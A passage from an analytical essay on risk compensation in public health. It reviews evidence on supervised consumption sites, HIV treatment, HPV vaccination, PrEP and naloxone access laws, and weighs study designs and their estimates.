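| Toronto, beyond 500 m, 2017 and 2019 | Its own past | −24% (p = 0.38) |

The two studies with proper comparison areas found no overall effect, although the Ontario study found fewer deaths with more booth time in London and Thunder Bay. The largest reductions come from studies without a control group. Toronto's 67% reduction is hard to attribute to the sites alone, since it compares only three months of 2017 with the same three months of 2019.

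Yet one would expect these provincial results even if the sites worked perfectly. By one estimate, Ontario's sites covered less than 1% of the occasions when people in the province risked an overdose. Most people who die of an overdose are at home and using alone, and more and more of them smoke their drugs, which few Canadian sites supervise. If the sites prevented every death on their premises, the provincial total would fall by around 1%, which no study of this kind could detect.

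The British Columbia result is also very imprecise. Panagiotoglou (2022), in *Evaluating the population-level effects of overdose prevention sites and supervised consumption sites*, studied 25 sites that opened across 14 of the province's 89 health areas. She had to leave out the Downtown Eastside because nowhere else resembled it. She estimated the effect on the monthly trend, so small differences add up over time. After a year, the interval runs from about 2.8 fewer to 1.1 more deaths per 100,000 people each month, compared with a Canadian average of about 1.8 in 2023. We therefore can't tell from this study whether riskier drug use offset the sites' benefits.

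### The retracted meta-analysis

Researchers often pool small, imprecise studies in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. May, Bennett and Holloway (2018) pooled eight studies in *The impact of medically supervised injection centres on drug-related harms*. They found a small benefit when they assumed every study measured the same underlying effect, and none when they let the true effect differ between studies. In Seattle, where officials were considering a site, MyNorthwest (2018) reported the result under the headline *Damning study shows Seattle's heroin injection advocates are dead wrong*.

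The *International Journal of Drug Policy* soon retracted the paper. After two critical reviews, May and colleagues agreed that they should not have combined deaths, crime, equipment sharing and problem drug use into a single measure. Such a measure can hide the risk compensation that a study is looking for. If a hypothetical site cut deaths by 20% and raised injecting by 20%, the average effect on "harm" would be zero, even though the site had both saved lives and encouraged drug use.

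Some supporters of the sites drew too much from the retraction. Filter's *Faulty Study Questioning Effectiveness of Safer Consumption Spaces Now Retracted* argued that people could again rely on the research showing that sites work, but removing a bad average does not strengthen the underlying studies. May and colleagues had also analysed each outcome separately, finding less drug-related crime, no effect on overdose deaths or sharing, and more problematic heroin use or injecting. The last result supports the objection, and the mixing of outcomes does not explain it, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a withdrawn paper and rests on at most eight studies. A better analysis would pool each outcome separately, though there may be too few comparable studies of drug use to pool.

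### Crime and disorder

The evidence on crime is more reassuring than the evidence on deaths. *Impact of a medically supervised safer injecting facility on drug dealing* (Wood, Tyndall and colleagues, 2006) compared police records for Insite's neighbourhood in the years before and after it opened. Drug trafficking offences went from 124 to 116, assaults and robberies from 174 to 180, and vehicle thefts and break-ins from 302 to 227. Early studies in Sydney found no change in thefts, robberies or drug offences, according to *Toronto's Supervised Consumption Sites and Local Crime*.

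Chalfin and colleagues ran a stronger test in New York. They used difference-in-differences to compare changes in the areas around the two new sites with changes around 17 needle exchanges that did not supervise drug use. Their records ran from January 2019 to December 2022, including 13 months after the sites opened.

| Outcome | Change within about 6 city blocks (95% confidence interval) | Change within about 18 city blocks (95% confidence interval) |
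|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | −7.8% (−25.8 to 14.5) | −21.4% (−41.3 to 5.2) |
| Property crime | +2.1% (−17.0 to 25.6) | −11.1% (−26.1 to 6.9) |
| Emergency calls about crime | −28.5% (−62.3 to 35.6) | −15.9% (−25.1 to −5.6) |
| Nuisance complaints | +2.5% (−30.1 to 50.3) | −16.6% (−47.7 to 33.1) |
| Drug arrests | −82.7% (−89.9 to −70.4) | −74.5% (−87.0 to −50.0) |

The study found no significant increase in crime or complaints, but its intervals don't rule out a rise of a quarter in property crime close to the sites. With only two sites, the true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals suggest. Both sites had also been needle exchanges for years, so the study measures the effect of adding supervised drug use to an existing service. Opening a site on a street with no drug service might have a different effect.

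Aggravated assaults near the sites rose by 30.4% relative to the comparison areas. Chalfin and colleagues called this not statistically significant, but their standard error of about 11% implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 62%, which excludes zero. The increase amounts to less than one extra assault a month at each site. Simple assaults fell by 19.7%, and police have some discretion over which category to use, so officers may have classified similar incidents differently. Complaints about abandoned vehicles rose by 591% for no obvious reason, which suggests that a change in any single category is weak evidence.

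Drug arrests fell steeply because the city promised that police would not interfere with clients, so arrests cannot be used to measure how much drug dealing there was. Less policing could also have changed how much other crime officers noticed and recorded, though calls from the public would not be affected in the same way.

In Toronto, Panagiotoglou's team at McGill University examined about ten years of police data within 400 metres of nine sites. Break-ins jumped in some areas when the sites opened and later declined, as did robberies, while assaults and car thefts showed no link to the openings, according to CityNews' *No link between supervised consumption sites and crime rates* (2026). The researchers could not say why crime later fell, but police initiatives may have contributed. *Overdose Prevention Centers and Neighborhood Commercial Activity in New York City* (Allen, Basaraba and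 colleagues, 2026) found no significant change in foot traffic or consumer spending near the two sites there.

### When drug use moves to a neighbourhood

Residents near a site often say that drug use has increased, while researchers reply that it has not. Both can be right if the site draws people from elsewhere. Suppose people inject 1,000 times a day in a city, including 50 times in one neighbourhood, all outdoors. A site opens there and takes in 120 injections a day, 40 from the local streets and 80 from other parts of the city. The city still has 1,000 injections a day, but the neighbourhood now has 130, of which only 10 are outdoors. Residents see fewer people injecting but many more coming and going, and some of the newcomers may buy drugs nearby or leave needles behind.

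Relocation of this kind is not risk compensation. The people who moved are no more reckless than before, so the offset share for overdose deaths stays at zero. Relocation still harms people who did not choose it, often in areas that were already poor. The British Home Office opposes consumption rooms partly because of this "honeypot effect". Testing the residents' complaint requires evidence from their street, but that evidence cannot show that drug use has increased overall.

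Discarded needles are a common complaint. Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, defended closing sites by saying that needles were "all over the place", including in parks, according to Global News' *Premier Doug Ford, health minister defend supervised consumption site closures* (2026). In Glasgow, people made 175 complaints about needles near the Thistle in its first four months. The city council says that drug litter at local hotspots then fell by 79% between May and November. The early complaints may still have been justified, and without figures from before the opening, it is unclear whether the Thistle made litter better or worse. In Vancouver, researchers made counts before and after Insite opened, and Kerr and colleagues report that public drug use and discarded syringes both fell.

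Police and prosecutors also object that they must overlook offences at a known address. The federal prosecutor for Manhattan called New York's sites unlawful and threatened to close them. Where police limit enforcement for several blocks around a site, as they seem to have done in New York, dealers may benefit as well as clients. The reduced enforcement could attract drug activity even if the site itself did not, and studies cannot easily separate the two effects. However, Scotland's policing inspectorate credited the Thistle with a "small but significant" reduction in local drug deaths.

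### Closures in Canada and the evaluation in Glasgow

If sites encourage drug use, overdoses should eventually fall after they close, so closures offer a test. Ontario closed nine sites in April 2025 because they were near schools or daycares. In March 2026 it told the others that it would end their funding, and CityNews' *Harm reduction advocates call Ford government decision to end consumption site funding 'cowardly'* (2026) gives the cut-off date as June 13. The order did not apply to at least two privately funded sites in Toronto. The province is instead paying for 28 treatment hubs that aim for abstinence.

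Both sides can find support in the early figures. Ambulance crews across Ontario treated 604 suspected overdoses in the first quarter of 2025 and 1,024 in the third, according to Global News' *As clock ticks down for Ontario consumption sites*. But suspected overdose deaths fell from 703 in the first quarter of 2025 to 648 a year later, according to CityNews' *Advocates rally for supervised consumption sites as funding cuts expected in weeks* (2026).

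Ambulance calls could have risen without any rise in overdoses. Staff at Ontario's sites reversed more than 26,000 overdoses between 2020 and November 2025, or roughly 1,100 a quarter. Ambulance crews treated 420 more people in the third quarter than in the first, so overdoses that site staff would previously have handled could account for the whole increase. The fall in deaths is equally ambiguous, because deaths had been declining since the pandemic and might have declined faster with the sites open. A useful study would compare places that lost a site with similar places that did not. Gillian Kolla, a public health researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, has federal funding to study the effects of the closures over four years.

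Other provinces have also closed or cancelled sites. Alberta shut the sites in Calgary and Lethbridge in June 2026 (Global News, *Calgary, Lethbridge supervised consumption sites close, province shifts to treatment*, 2026). British Columbia cancelled a planned site in Vancouver after residents, businesses and the city objected (Global News, *B.C. government cancels Vancouver overdose prevention site*, 2026).

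In Glasgow, monthly visits to the Thistle rose from 336 in January 2025 to 1,533 in May 2026. This shows growing demand for the service, but not whether people in Glasgow were using more drugs. The rate of medical emergencies at the Thistle also rose. In its first year there were 93 emergencies in 7,827 injections, or 1.2 per 100, according to The Independent's *More than 600 referrals made from UK's first drug consumption room*. By May 2026 the totals had reached 186 emergencies and about 13,600 injections, which implies a rate of 1.6 per 100 since the first year ended.

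Clients taking larger doses because staff were there could explain the rise of a third in emergencies per injection, but so could changes in the drugs. Devon Marshall (2026) reports in *Drug consumption room records less cocaine but increasing heroin use since January 2026* that clients had shifted from cocaine towards heroin, which is more likely to stop a person's breathing. Nitazenes, synthetic opioids much stronger than heroin, were also spreading in Scotland. They probably contributed to an 11% rise in drug deaths in 2025, to 1,133 (Scottish Government, *National Mission on Drugs*, 2026). Nobody has died inside the Thistle, though a man died outside it in March 2026 and officials have not yet explained the circumstances. An independent evaluation will run until late 2029. To test for risk compensation, the evaluators would need to know which drugs clients took, and how much, both inside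 the Thistle and elsewhere.

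## Sexual behaviour after HIV treatment, HPV vaccination and PrEP, 1996 to 2026

Sexual behaviour is easier to study than drug use in one respect, because pregnancies and infections leave medical records. Researchers who study supervised consumption sites rarely know what drugs people take elsewhere. The main evidence on sexual behaviour concerns HIV treatment, vaccination against HPV (a virus that causes cervical cancer), and PrEP (a pill that prevents HIV). Behaviour seems to have become riskier after HIV treatment and PrEP, but not after HPV vaccination.

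### Sexual activity after effective HIV treatment

In 1996 doctors began to prescribe new drug combinations that kept most people with HIV from developing AIDS. Fewer Americans died of HIV afterwards, but more caught it. In *HIV Breakthroughs and Risky Sexual Behavior* (2006), Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman argue that the two trends were linked because people with HIV lived longer, felt healthier and had more sex.

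Lakdawalla and colleagues studied how HIV treatment affects sexual activity by using differences between states in who qualified for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. One person might get treatment while someone in another state with the same income and illness did not. Economists call such an eligibility rule an instrument, because it changes who gets treatment for reasons unrelated to the patient's behaviour. Comparing treated with untreated patients could make treatment appear to reduce sexual activity, because sicker people are more likely to get treatment and probably have less sex.

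Lakdawalla and colleagues estimated that HIV treatment more than doubled a patient's number of sexual partners, based on differences between states with generous and strict rules. To illustrate the calculation with invented figures, suppose that 70% of people with HIV get treatment in a generous state and 50% in a strict one, and that they average 1.7 and 1.5 partners a year, respectively. The generous rules raised treatment by 20 percentage points and the average by 0.2 partners, so treatment gave each additional patient one extra partner a year (0.2 divided by 0.2).

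The method works only if Medicaid rules affect sexual activity solely through HIV treatment. States with generous rules may have had larger gay communities or more tolerant attitudes, and Medicaid pays for other care that could make patients feel better.

Even if the estimate is right, much of the increase may not be risk compensation. A patient who feels well enough to date again has not become more reckless, just as a drug user whom naloxone keeps alive has not. The extra danger also falls mainly on the patient's partners. If a patient has twice as many partners, more of them will catch HIV unless treatment at least halves the chance of infecting each one. Modern treatment reduces that chance by far more than half. McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016), in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, describe it as making most patients non-infectious,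 so the same change in behaviour would now spread much less HIV.

### HPV vaccination and the Ontario birth-date cut-off

Human papillomavirus (HPV) is a very common sexually transmitted virus that usually clears up by itself but can cause cervical cancer if it persists. The vaccine Gardasil, which Canada licensed in 2006, protects against four types of the virus that together cause about 70% of cervical cancers. Health services offer it to girls at around age 12 or 13 to protect them before they first have sex.

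Some parents feared that girls vaccinated against HPV would feel safe from all sexually transmitted infections and have more partners or stop using condoms. Smith, Kaufman and colleagues (2014) note in *Effect of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination on clinical indicators of sexual behaviour* that this fear was a major reason for refusing the vaccine. The fear therefore left some girls unprotected against the virus, whether or not it was justified.

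Bednarczyk and colleagues made the first comparison based on medical records, covering 1,398 vaccinated and unvaccinated girls. Outcomes related to sexual activity were 29% more common among the vaccinated girls, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% less common to 80% more common. Researchers often cite the study as evidence that the vaccine has no effect on behaviour, but as Smith and colleagues point out, the sample was too small to rule out a substantial increase. The groups may also have differed from the start, since parents who accept the vaccine may view sex differently from parents who refuse it. Jena and colleagues later reduced this second problem by using American insurance records to compare how infection rates changed among vaccinated and unvaccinated girls, and found no increase they could attribute to the vaccine.

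Smith and colleagues compared girls born on either side of an eligibility cut-off, rather than families who had made different choices. Ontario began offering free vaccination to girls in grade 8, mostly at school, in September 2007. A girl born on December 31, 1993, had normally finished that grade a few months earlier, so her parents would have had to pay about $400, while a girl born one day later could get the vaccine free. This is called a regression discontinuity design, which *Strategies for evaluating the assumptions of the regression discontinuity design* (Smith, Lévesque and colleagues, 2016) describes as a way to avoid confounding when a cut-off decides who gets a program.

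The design is persuasive because no parent in 1993 could have timed a birth to qualify for a vaccine that did not yet exist, so cautious and permissive families should be equally common on both sides of the cut-off. But vaccination jumped from under 1% of ineligible girls to 51% of eligible ones. If the vaccine encouraged risky sex, pregnancies and infections should have jumped at the same point.

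The study covered 260,493 girls born from 1992 to 1995. Smith and colleagues counted pregnancies and sexually transmitted infections not caused by HPV between the start of grade 10 and March of grade 12. At least one occurred in 15,441 girls (5.9%). The proportion fell with each birth year, from 6.3% to 6.2%, 5.9% and 5.3%. The decline had begun before the program, so a simple before-and-after comparison might have misleadingly suggested that the vaccine made girls more careful.

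Smith and colleagues found no jump at the cut-off. Eligible girls had 0.99 times the risk of ineligible ones (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.06). Only half of the eligible girls had all three doses, which dilutes any effect of the vaccine itself. After correcting for this, much as in the Medicaid example, the estimated relative risk for vaccinated girls was 0.96 (0.81 to 1.14).

The interval is consistent with a rise of up to 14%, or about 9 more girls per 1,000 with a pregnancy or infection. If the vaccine removes 70% of the risk of cervical cancer, 14% more exposure to HPV would offset only about 6% of that benefit. But the vaccine doesn't prevent pregnancy or chlamydia, so it would not reduce the harm from any extra cases.

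The cut-off did not divide girls quite at random. It fell on January 1, so girls born just before it were the youngest in their school year and girls born just after it were the oldest in theirs. Girls born from January to March had more pregnancies and infections in every year of the study, so Smith and colleagues adjusted for this. Doctors had probably also recorded some genital warts as other infections. Because the vaccine prevents warts, this would have hidden a small rise in those other infections. Pregnancy is therefore the better measure, and it gave similar results. The records contain no information on condom use or number of partners.

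Dutch researchers asked about these and got mixed results. *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls*, a survey of 2,989 girls aged 16 and 17, reports that vaccinated girls had slightly fewer lifetime partners, but 19% higher odds of being sexually active and 29% lower odds of using condoms with a steady partner. They were also much more likely to use contraceptives, which could explain the lower condom use. As in Bednarczyk's study, the girls or their parents had chosen whether to vaccinate, so the Ontario result deserves more weight. In *HPV vaccination has not increased sexual activity or accelerated sexual debut*, Brouwer, Delinger and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion as the Ontario team about college-aged Americans of both sexes.

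### What blinded trials of PrEP leave out

PrEP, or pre-exposure prophylaxis, is medicine that HIV-negative people take to prevent infection. American regulators approved the first PrEP drug, Truvada, in 2012, based mainly on three placebo-controlled trials. According to *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour*, those trials had shown no risk compensation by then.

But blinded trials were unlikely to show any increase in risk-taking. In a trial such as iPrEx, which enrolled men who have sex with men, some participants take the drug and others take an identical dummy pill, or placebo, and nobody knows who has which. The participants also do not know whether the drug works, because the trial is meant to find that out. A man who might be taking a dummy pill has good reason to keep using condoms. If some men do take more risks because they think they have the real drug, they should be equally common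 in both groups, so comparing the groups will not reveal them. This helps researchers measure what the drug does in the body, and McCormack and colleagues say that excluding risk compensation was one purpose of the placebo. Such trials do not show what people will do once a doctor tells them that they are protected.

McCormack and colleagues designed PROUD to answer that question. At 13 clinics in England, they enrolled 544 men who had recently had anal sex without a condom. They randomly assigned 275 to start PrEP immediately and 269 to wait a year. The men knew which group they were in, so the difference in infections reflected both the drug's effect and any change in behaviour.

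Three men in the group offered PrEP immediately caught HIV, compared with 20 in the group that had to wait. The rates were 1.2 and 9.0 infections per 100 people per year, a reduction of 86% (90% confidence interval 64% to 96%). One of the three had probably caught HIV before he started PrEP, and the other two seem to have stopped taking it. The trial's steering committee ended the wait early and offered the drug to everyone.

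After a year, 21% of the immediate group reported having had receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners in the previous 90 days, compared with 12% of the other group. This evidence is only suggestive, because total numbers of partners did not differ significantly and only 406 men answered the questionnaire. If the difference is real, it shows the safeguard's effect on behaviour more directly than most of the drug research can, because the groups were alike at the start.

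### More infections or more tests

Condoms protect against gonorrhoea, chlamydia and syphilis but PrEP pills do not, so these infections should rise if PrEP users give up condoms. In PROUD, doctors diagnosed at least one of these infections in 57% of the group given PrEP immediately and 50% of the group that waited for it.

PrEP users are also tested more often, because they return to the clinic every three months for a new prescription. Many of these infections cause no symptoms, so more frequent testing finds more of them. Suppose 100 men each catch one infection a year. Forty get symptoms and see a doctor, while the other 60 have no symptoms and recover after three months. With one routine test a year, a clinic finds about a quarter of the symptomless infections, so it records 40 + 15 = 55 cases. With a test every three months, it finds them all and records 100. Diagnoses rise by 82% with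 no change in the men's behaviour.

In PROUD, the immediate group had an average of 4.2 screens and the other group 3.6. After adjusting for this, McCormack and colleagues found that the odds of an infection were 1.07 times as high with PrEP (90% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.46). They concluded that there was no evidence of an increase, which is fair, but the interval does not exclude a fairly large increase. PROUD was the pilot for a planned trial of 5,000 people.

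A larger Australian study did find an increase. *Association of HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis With Incidence of Sexually Transmitted Infections* (Traeger, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2019) followed 2,981 people in Victoria, nearly all gay or bisexual men, after they enrolled in a program that supplied PrEP. For 1,378 of them, clinic records also showed their infections in the year before they enrolled. The rates below are infections per 100 people per year.

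| Participants | Year before | During the program | Increase | Increase after adjusting for testing (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,378 | 69.5 | 98.4 | 41% | 12% (2% to 23%) |
| 837 new to PrEP | 55.1 | 94.2 | 71% | 21% (6% to 39%) |
| 541 who had used PrEP before | 92.4 | 104.1 | 13% | 5% (−8% to 19%) |

More frequent testing accounted for roughly seven-tenths of the apparent increase in sexually transmitted infections. The remaining increase was larger among men new to PrEP, as one would expect if the drug had changed their behaviour. The increase was clearest for chlamydia, while the adjusted changes for gonorrhoea and syphilis were not statistically significant.

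The adjusted figures could still understate or overstate PrEP's effect. Men sometimes get tested because they have symptoms or a partner has told them of an infection, so adjusting for tests can remove part of a real increase. But the study had no comparison group without PrEP to show whether infections were rising among gay men in Victoria anyway. Some men may also have sought PrEP because they already planned to have more partners.

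A minority of participants accounted for the rise. A quarter had 76% of all the infections during the program, while about half had none. Having many partners and taking part in group sex predicted infection. After Traeger and colleagues accounted for these factors, condom use did not predict infection. They suggested that men starting PrEP might have joined different sexual networks, a change that a survey about condoms would not detect.

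An earlier review covered 17 open-label studies, in which participants knew they were taking PrEP. According to Traeger and colleagues, it also found more anal sex without condoms and more bacterial infections, especially rectal ones, after men started PrEP. However, many of the studies had poor data on infections before PrEP, and few allowed for the extra testing. The review is therefore stronger evidence that risky sex increased than it is for any particular figure for infections.

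### How HIV fell while men used fewer condoms

PrEP could also affect men who don't take it, for example if condoms stop being the norm. Holt, Lea and Mao (2018) examined this in *Community-level changes in condom use and uptake of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis*, using yearly surveys of gay and bisexual men in Melbourne and Sydney. They analysed answers from 16,827 men who had had casual partners in the previous six months.

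| Share of men with casual partners | 2013 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always used condoms | 46% | 42% | 31% |
| HIV-negative, on PrEP, had sex without condoms | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| HIV-negative or untested, not on PrEP, had sex without condoms | 30% | 31% | 29% |

(The published counts for 2013 imply that about 51% always used condoms, which would make the fall steeper.)

The bottom row shows no increase in unprotected sex among men without PrEP, but the share should have fallen. Australian PrEP programs sought out men at high risk, many of whom were already having sex without condoms, and these men left the bottom row when they started PrEP. Other men may have taken their place by giving up condoms without taking PrEP, or most new PrEP users may have previously relied on condoms. The surveys questioned a different sample each year, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.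 In an article by Vogt for the medical site Consultant360, a member of the research team said of the idea that men without PrEP were also using condoms less, "Our data suggest but don't prove that."

New HIV infections still fell in both states. Holt and colleagues concluded that the rise in PrEP use seemed to have outweighed the fall in condom use, but that it was too early to judge the long-term effect. Better testing and treatment of HIV-positive men also contributed to the decline, although they had not led to large falls before PrEP arrived.

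HIV can fall in this way if PrEP reaches the men at greatest risk. In the PROUD trial, men waiting for PrEP caught HIV at about seven times the estimated rate among all gay men at English sexual health clinics. The following example uses 1,000 hypothetical men and assumes that PrEP cuts risk by 86%, as it did in PROUD.

| Group | Men | HIV infections a year before PrEP | After PrEP |
|---|---|---|---|
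| Many partners, no condoms; start PrEP | 200 | 18 | 2.5 |
| Fewer partners, no condoms; change nothing | 300 | 6 | 6 |
| Use condoms; give them up without taking PrEP | 200 | 2 | 4 |
| Keep using condoms | 300 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 29 | 15.5 |

In this example, condom use falls from 50% to 30%, the share of men with no protection stays at 50%, and HIV infections fall by almost half. But 200 men have doubled their own risk. If everyone in a community hears that HIV is declining, some people who do not take the drug may still drop a precaution because of it. The example leaves out later infections. Each infection prevented this year removes a possible source of infection next year, so these men's later risk would be lower than the example shows.

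In New South Wales, PrEP use among surveyed men who reported high-risk behaviour rose from 3% in 2015 to 67% in 2020 and then levelled off, according to *Progress towards the UNAIDS 2030 HIV prevention target in New South Wales*. *Variations in HIV Prevention Coverage in Subpopulations* reports that by 2021, 75% of men with casual partners across Australia were protected by condoms, PrEP or HIV treatment that keeps the virus at undetectable levels. This share had risen since 2017 even though condom use fell. Coverage was lower among younger men, bisexual men and men in suburbs with fewer gay residents, so these groups would be most at risk if their condom use fell faster than their PrEP use rose.

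The remaining harm comes mostly from infections other than HIV. They are usually treatable, but more treatment gives bacteria more chances to become resistant to antibiotics, which would harm people who never used PrEP. In HCPLive's *Introduction of PrEP Coincides With Drop in Condom Use*, an outside expert noted that the worst consequences of gonorrhoea and chlamydia, such as infertility, occur in women. The female partners of bisexual men could therefore be harmed too. PrEP may also reduce these infections eventually. Traeger and colleagues cite a modelling study in which testing PrEP users often enough and treating them quickly lowered infections among gay and bisexual men overall, even though PrEP users took more risks.

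### Why PrEP changed behaviour and the HPV vaccine did not

Men on PrEP generally knew more about their protection than girls vaccinated against HPV. A man on PrEP has usually asked for it, takes a pill every day and sees a clinician every three months, while a girl vaccinated at school may barely remember what the injection was for. *Human Papillomavirus (HPV) Vaccination and Adolescent Girls' Knowledge and Sexuality* (Turiho, Muhwezi and colleagues, 2015) found that fewer than a quarter of vaccinated girls in western Uganda knew much about HPV or the vaccine, and that vaccination did not predict how risky girls thought sex was. In the PrEP trials, signs of risk compensation appeared once participants knew they had the real drug. But awareness cannot explain everything, because many of the Australian men who took PrEP had no infections and may not have changed their behaviour.

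PrEP also removes a much larger and more immediate danger than the HPV vaccine does. Among the men waiting for PrEP in PROUD, about one in eleven caught HIV each year, and treatment for HIV is lifelong. The HPV vaccine lowers the risk of a cancer that usually takes decades to develop. Pregnancy and other infections are more pressing concerns for a teenager deciding whether to have sex or use a condom, and the vaccine protects against neither.

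A safeguard can lead people to relax a precaution only if they were taking it because of the danger. Gay men had adopted condoms largely because of AIDS, so a drug that prevented HIV removed the main reason for using them. *Condoms are … like public transit*, based on interviews with 19 HIV-negative gay men in Vancouver, reports that ideas of safety based on consistent condom use were "eroding" as other methods became better known. Few girls, by contrast, can have been avoiding sex for fear of HPV. Illness, rather than fear, had often limited the sex lives of people with HIV who received the new drugs after 1996, and their sexual activity could recover along with their health.

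## Naloxone access laws and the disputed rise in opioid misuse, 2010 to 2026

Naloxone protects against a more immediate danger than PrEP does, since an opioid overdose can kill within minutes. Opioid users therefore have a strong reason to notice when the danger shrinks. But people who overdose usually lose consciousness, so they depend on someone nearby who has naloxone and will use it. American states passed laws to make this help more common, and economists have compared states that passed them at different times to test whether opioid use became riskier.

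### What the laws allowed

American regulators approved naloxone in 1971, but for decades pharmacies supplied it only to patients with a prescription. This rule was a poor fit for naloxone because people who are overdosing cannot give it to themselves, and most witnesses to overdoses are other drug users. Doctors and bystanders also feared legal trouble. Doleac and Mukherjee's working paper and Peet, Powell and Pacula's *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone* (2024) describe several ways states dealt with these problems.

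| Kind of provision | What it does |
|---|---|
| Legal immunity | Protects people who prescribe, supply or give naloxone from lawsuits or prosecution |
| Third-party prescription | Lets a doctor prescribe for a friend or relative of the person at risk |
| Standing or protocol order | Lets a pharmacist supply anyone who meets set criteria, without an individual prescription |
| Pharmacist prescribing | Lets a pharmacist write the prescription |

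New Mexico passed the first naloxone access law in 2001, and by mid-2017 every state allowed third-party prescriptions or standing orders. Peet and colleagues cite research showing that pharmacies dispensed hardly any more naloxone under laws that still required each patient to get a prescription from a doctor. But states often passed several provisions at once, so their effects are hard to separate. Many states also passed Good Samaritan laws, which limit the legal liability of people who help someone in an overdose.

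### How emergency visits can rise without riskier behaviour

Doleac and Mukherjee proposed that naloxone access laws could increase opioid use through risk compensation and by saving the lives of people who then continue to use drugs. The second effect can raise emergency visits even if nobody takes more risks.

Suppose a city has 1,000 opioid users, and 20 new users replace the 20 who die each year. One user in ten overdoses each year. Without naloxone, a fifth of those who overdose die before help arrives, and the rest reach an emergency room. Once naloxone becomes available, it halves the risk of death, so 10 more users are alive in the second year than would otherwise have been. These 10 have already overdosed once, so suppose that 3 of them overdose again.

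| | Without naloxone | First year with naloxone | Second year with naloxone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Overdoses | 100 | 100 | 103 |
| Deaths | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Emergency visits | 80 | 90 | 93 |

Emergency visits rise by 16% within two years, although naloxone has not led anyone to start using drugs, take a larger dose or put off quitting. Most of the extra patients are people who would previously have died.

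Deaths also fall by half in this example, which offers a way to tell the two channels apart. Deaths should fall if survival explains the extra emergency visits, but stay level if users take enough extra risks to cancel naloxone's benefit. Doleac and Mukherjee reported that visits rose while deaths stayed level, so their finding on deaths is as important to their argument as their finding on visits.

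### Doleac and Mukherjee's estimates

Doleac and Mukherjee used difference-in-differences, relying on the fact that states adopted the laws at different times. They counted a state as having broad access once it allowed third-party prescriptions or standing orders. By the end of 2015, when their data end, 40 states and the District of Columbia had such a law. They adjusted for police numbers, other opioid laws and a linear trend in each state. But like the early studies of seat-belt laws, they risked using early adopters as controls for later ones.

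They concentrated on urban areas, where witnesses are more common and ambulances arrive sooner. They used death certificates for 2010 to 2015 to measure deaths, and hospital records for 2006 to 2015 to measure emergency visits. The crime figures came from 410 police jurisdictions, which covered about 14% of the American population and included few of the largest cities. The intervals below are approximate and come from the published standard errors.

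| Outcome | Level in 2010 | Estimated change after a law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid-related emergency visits per state each quarter | 1,738 | +15% | +2% to +29% |
| Opioid-related thefts per million people each month | 1.4 | +30% | 0% to +61% |
| All thefts per million people each month | 1,832 | +0.3% | −1% to +2% |
| Opioid deaths per 100,000 people each month | 0.60 | +1% | −8% to +10% |
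| Opioid deaths in the Midwest, per 100,000 each month | 0.66 | +14% | +2% to +26% |
| Fentanyl deaths in the Midwest, per 100,000 each month | 0.09 | +84% | −5% to +174% |

Arrests for possessing opioids also rose by 17% and arrests for selling them by 27%. Google searches for drug rehabilitation fell by 1.4%, which Doleac and Mukherjee took as tentative evidence that fewer people wanted to quit. They concluded that users had responded to naloxone by taking opioids more often or in stronger forms, and that this had cancelled the benefit, which corresponds to an offset share of about 100% for deaths.

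The percentage increase in theft is large, but it amounts to only one more opioid-related theft every two years in a city of 100,000 people. Arrests depend on what the police choose to look for, as Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledge, so the emergency visits are the strongest evidence that opioid use increased.

Naloxone probably saved too few people for survival alone to explain the extra visits. At 0.6 deaths per 100,000 people a month, a state with 5 million people in urban areas would have about 90 opioid deaths a quarter. If naloxone prevented half of them, at most 45 more people would initially reach an emergency room, but Doleac and Mukherjee estimated 266 extra visits. Some survivors would return after later overdoses, but 21 of the 41 laws had been in force for less than a year when the data ended.

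Another possibility is that people began responding to overdoses differently. According to the health writer Jan Greene, critics pointed out that anyone revived with naloxone is supposed to go to an emergency room. Some witnesses may also have called an ambulance because they knew the crew could help. Doleac and Mukherjee considered this explanation, but expected deaths to fall if it were true. They also cited a Baltimore survey in which people were less inclined to call for help after naloxone training, which would make emergency records understate any rise in overdoses.

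The emergency figures are also weak because they count visits without adjusting for a state's size. In 2010, the states that would adopt the laws early averaged 2,420 visits a quarter, compared with 898 in the states that would adopt them late. If visits had risen by 20% everywhere, the early adopters would have gained 484 visits a quarter and the late adopters 180. That gap of 304 is larger than the estimated effect of the laws. Adjusting for a straight-line trend in each state removes the gap if visits grow steadily, but not if growth speeds up around the time of the laws.

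Several checks support Doleac and Mukherjee's findings. Before states adopted the laws, their emergency visits, deaths and thefts showed no clear trend relative to states without them. The laws also had no apparent effect on suicides, heart disease deaths or fatal car crashes, which would probably have changed if the laws had merely coincided with economic despair or worsening health. Controlling for Medicaid expansion made little difference.

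### Policy advice and the published version

Doleac and Mukherjee never recommended withdrawing naloxone. They wrote in the working paper that their findings did not necessarily mean states should stop supplying it, and that health officials should prepare for changes in behaviour. They repeated this in *The moral hazard of life-saving innovations* (2018), a reply to their early critics, and asked for more drug treatment and better ways to get people into it after an overdose. This advice rested partly on evidence that deaths rose after the laws in places with little treatment and fell in places with more. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the differences between these places were not statistically significant.

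By the August 2021 revision, the paper had a new title without the phrase "moral hazard", and its abstract no longer mentioned the Midwest or fentanyl. The abstract of the 2022 article still reports more emergency visits and more opioid-related theft, with "no net measurable reduction" in deaths. But it adds that naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction" and that its effect on the death toll may be limited without other measures. The main results remained after peer review, but the most alarming claim, that naloxone laws had raised deaths in one region, became less prominent.

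### Laws as a stand-in for naloxone in hand

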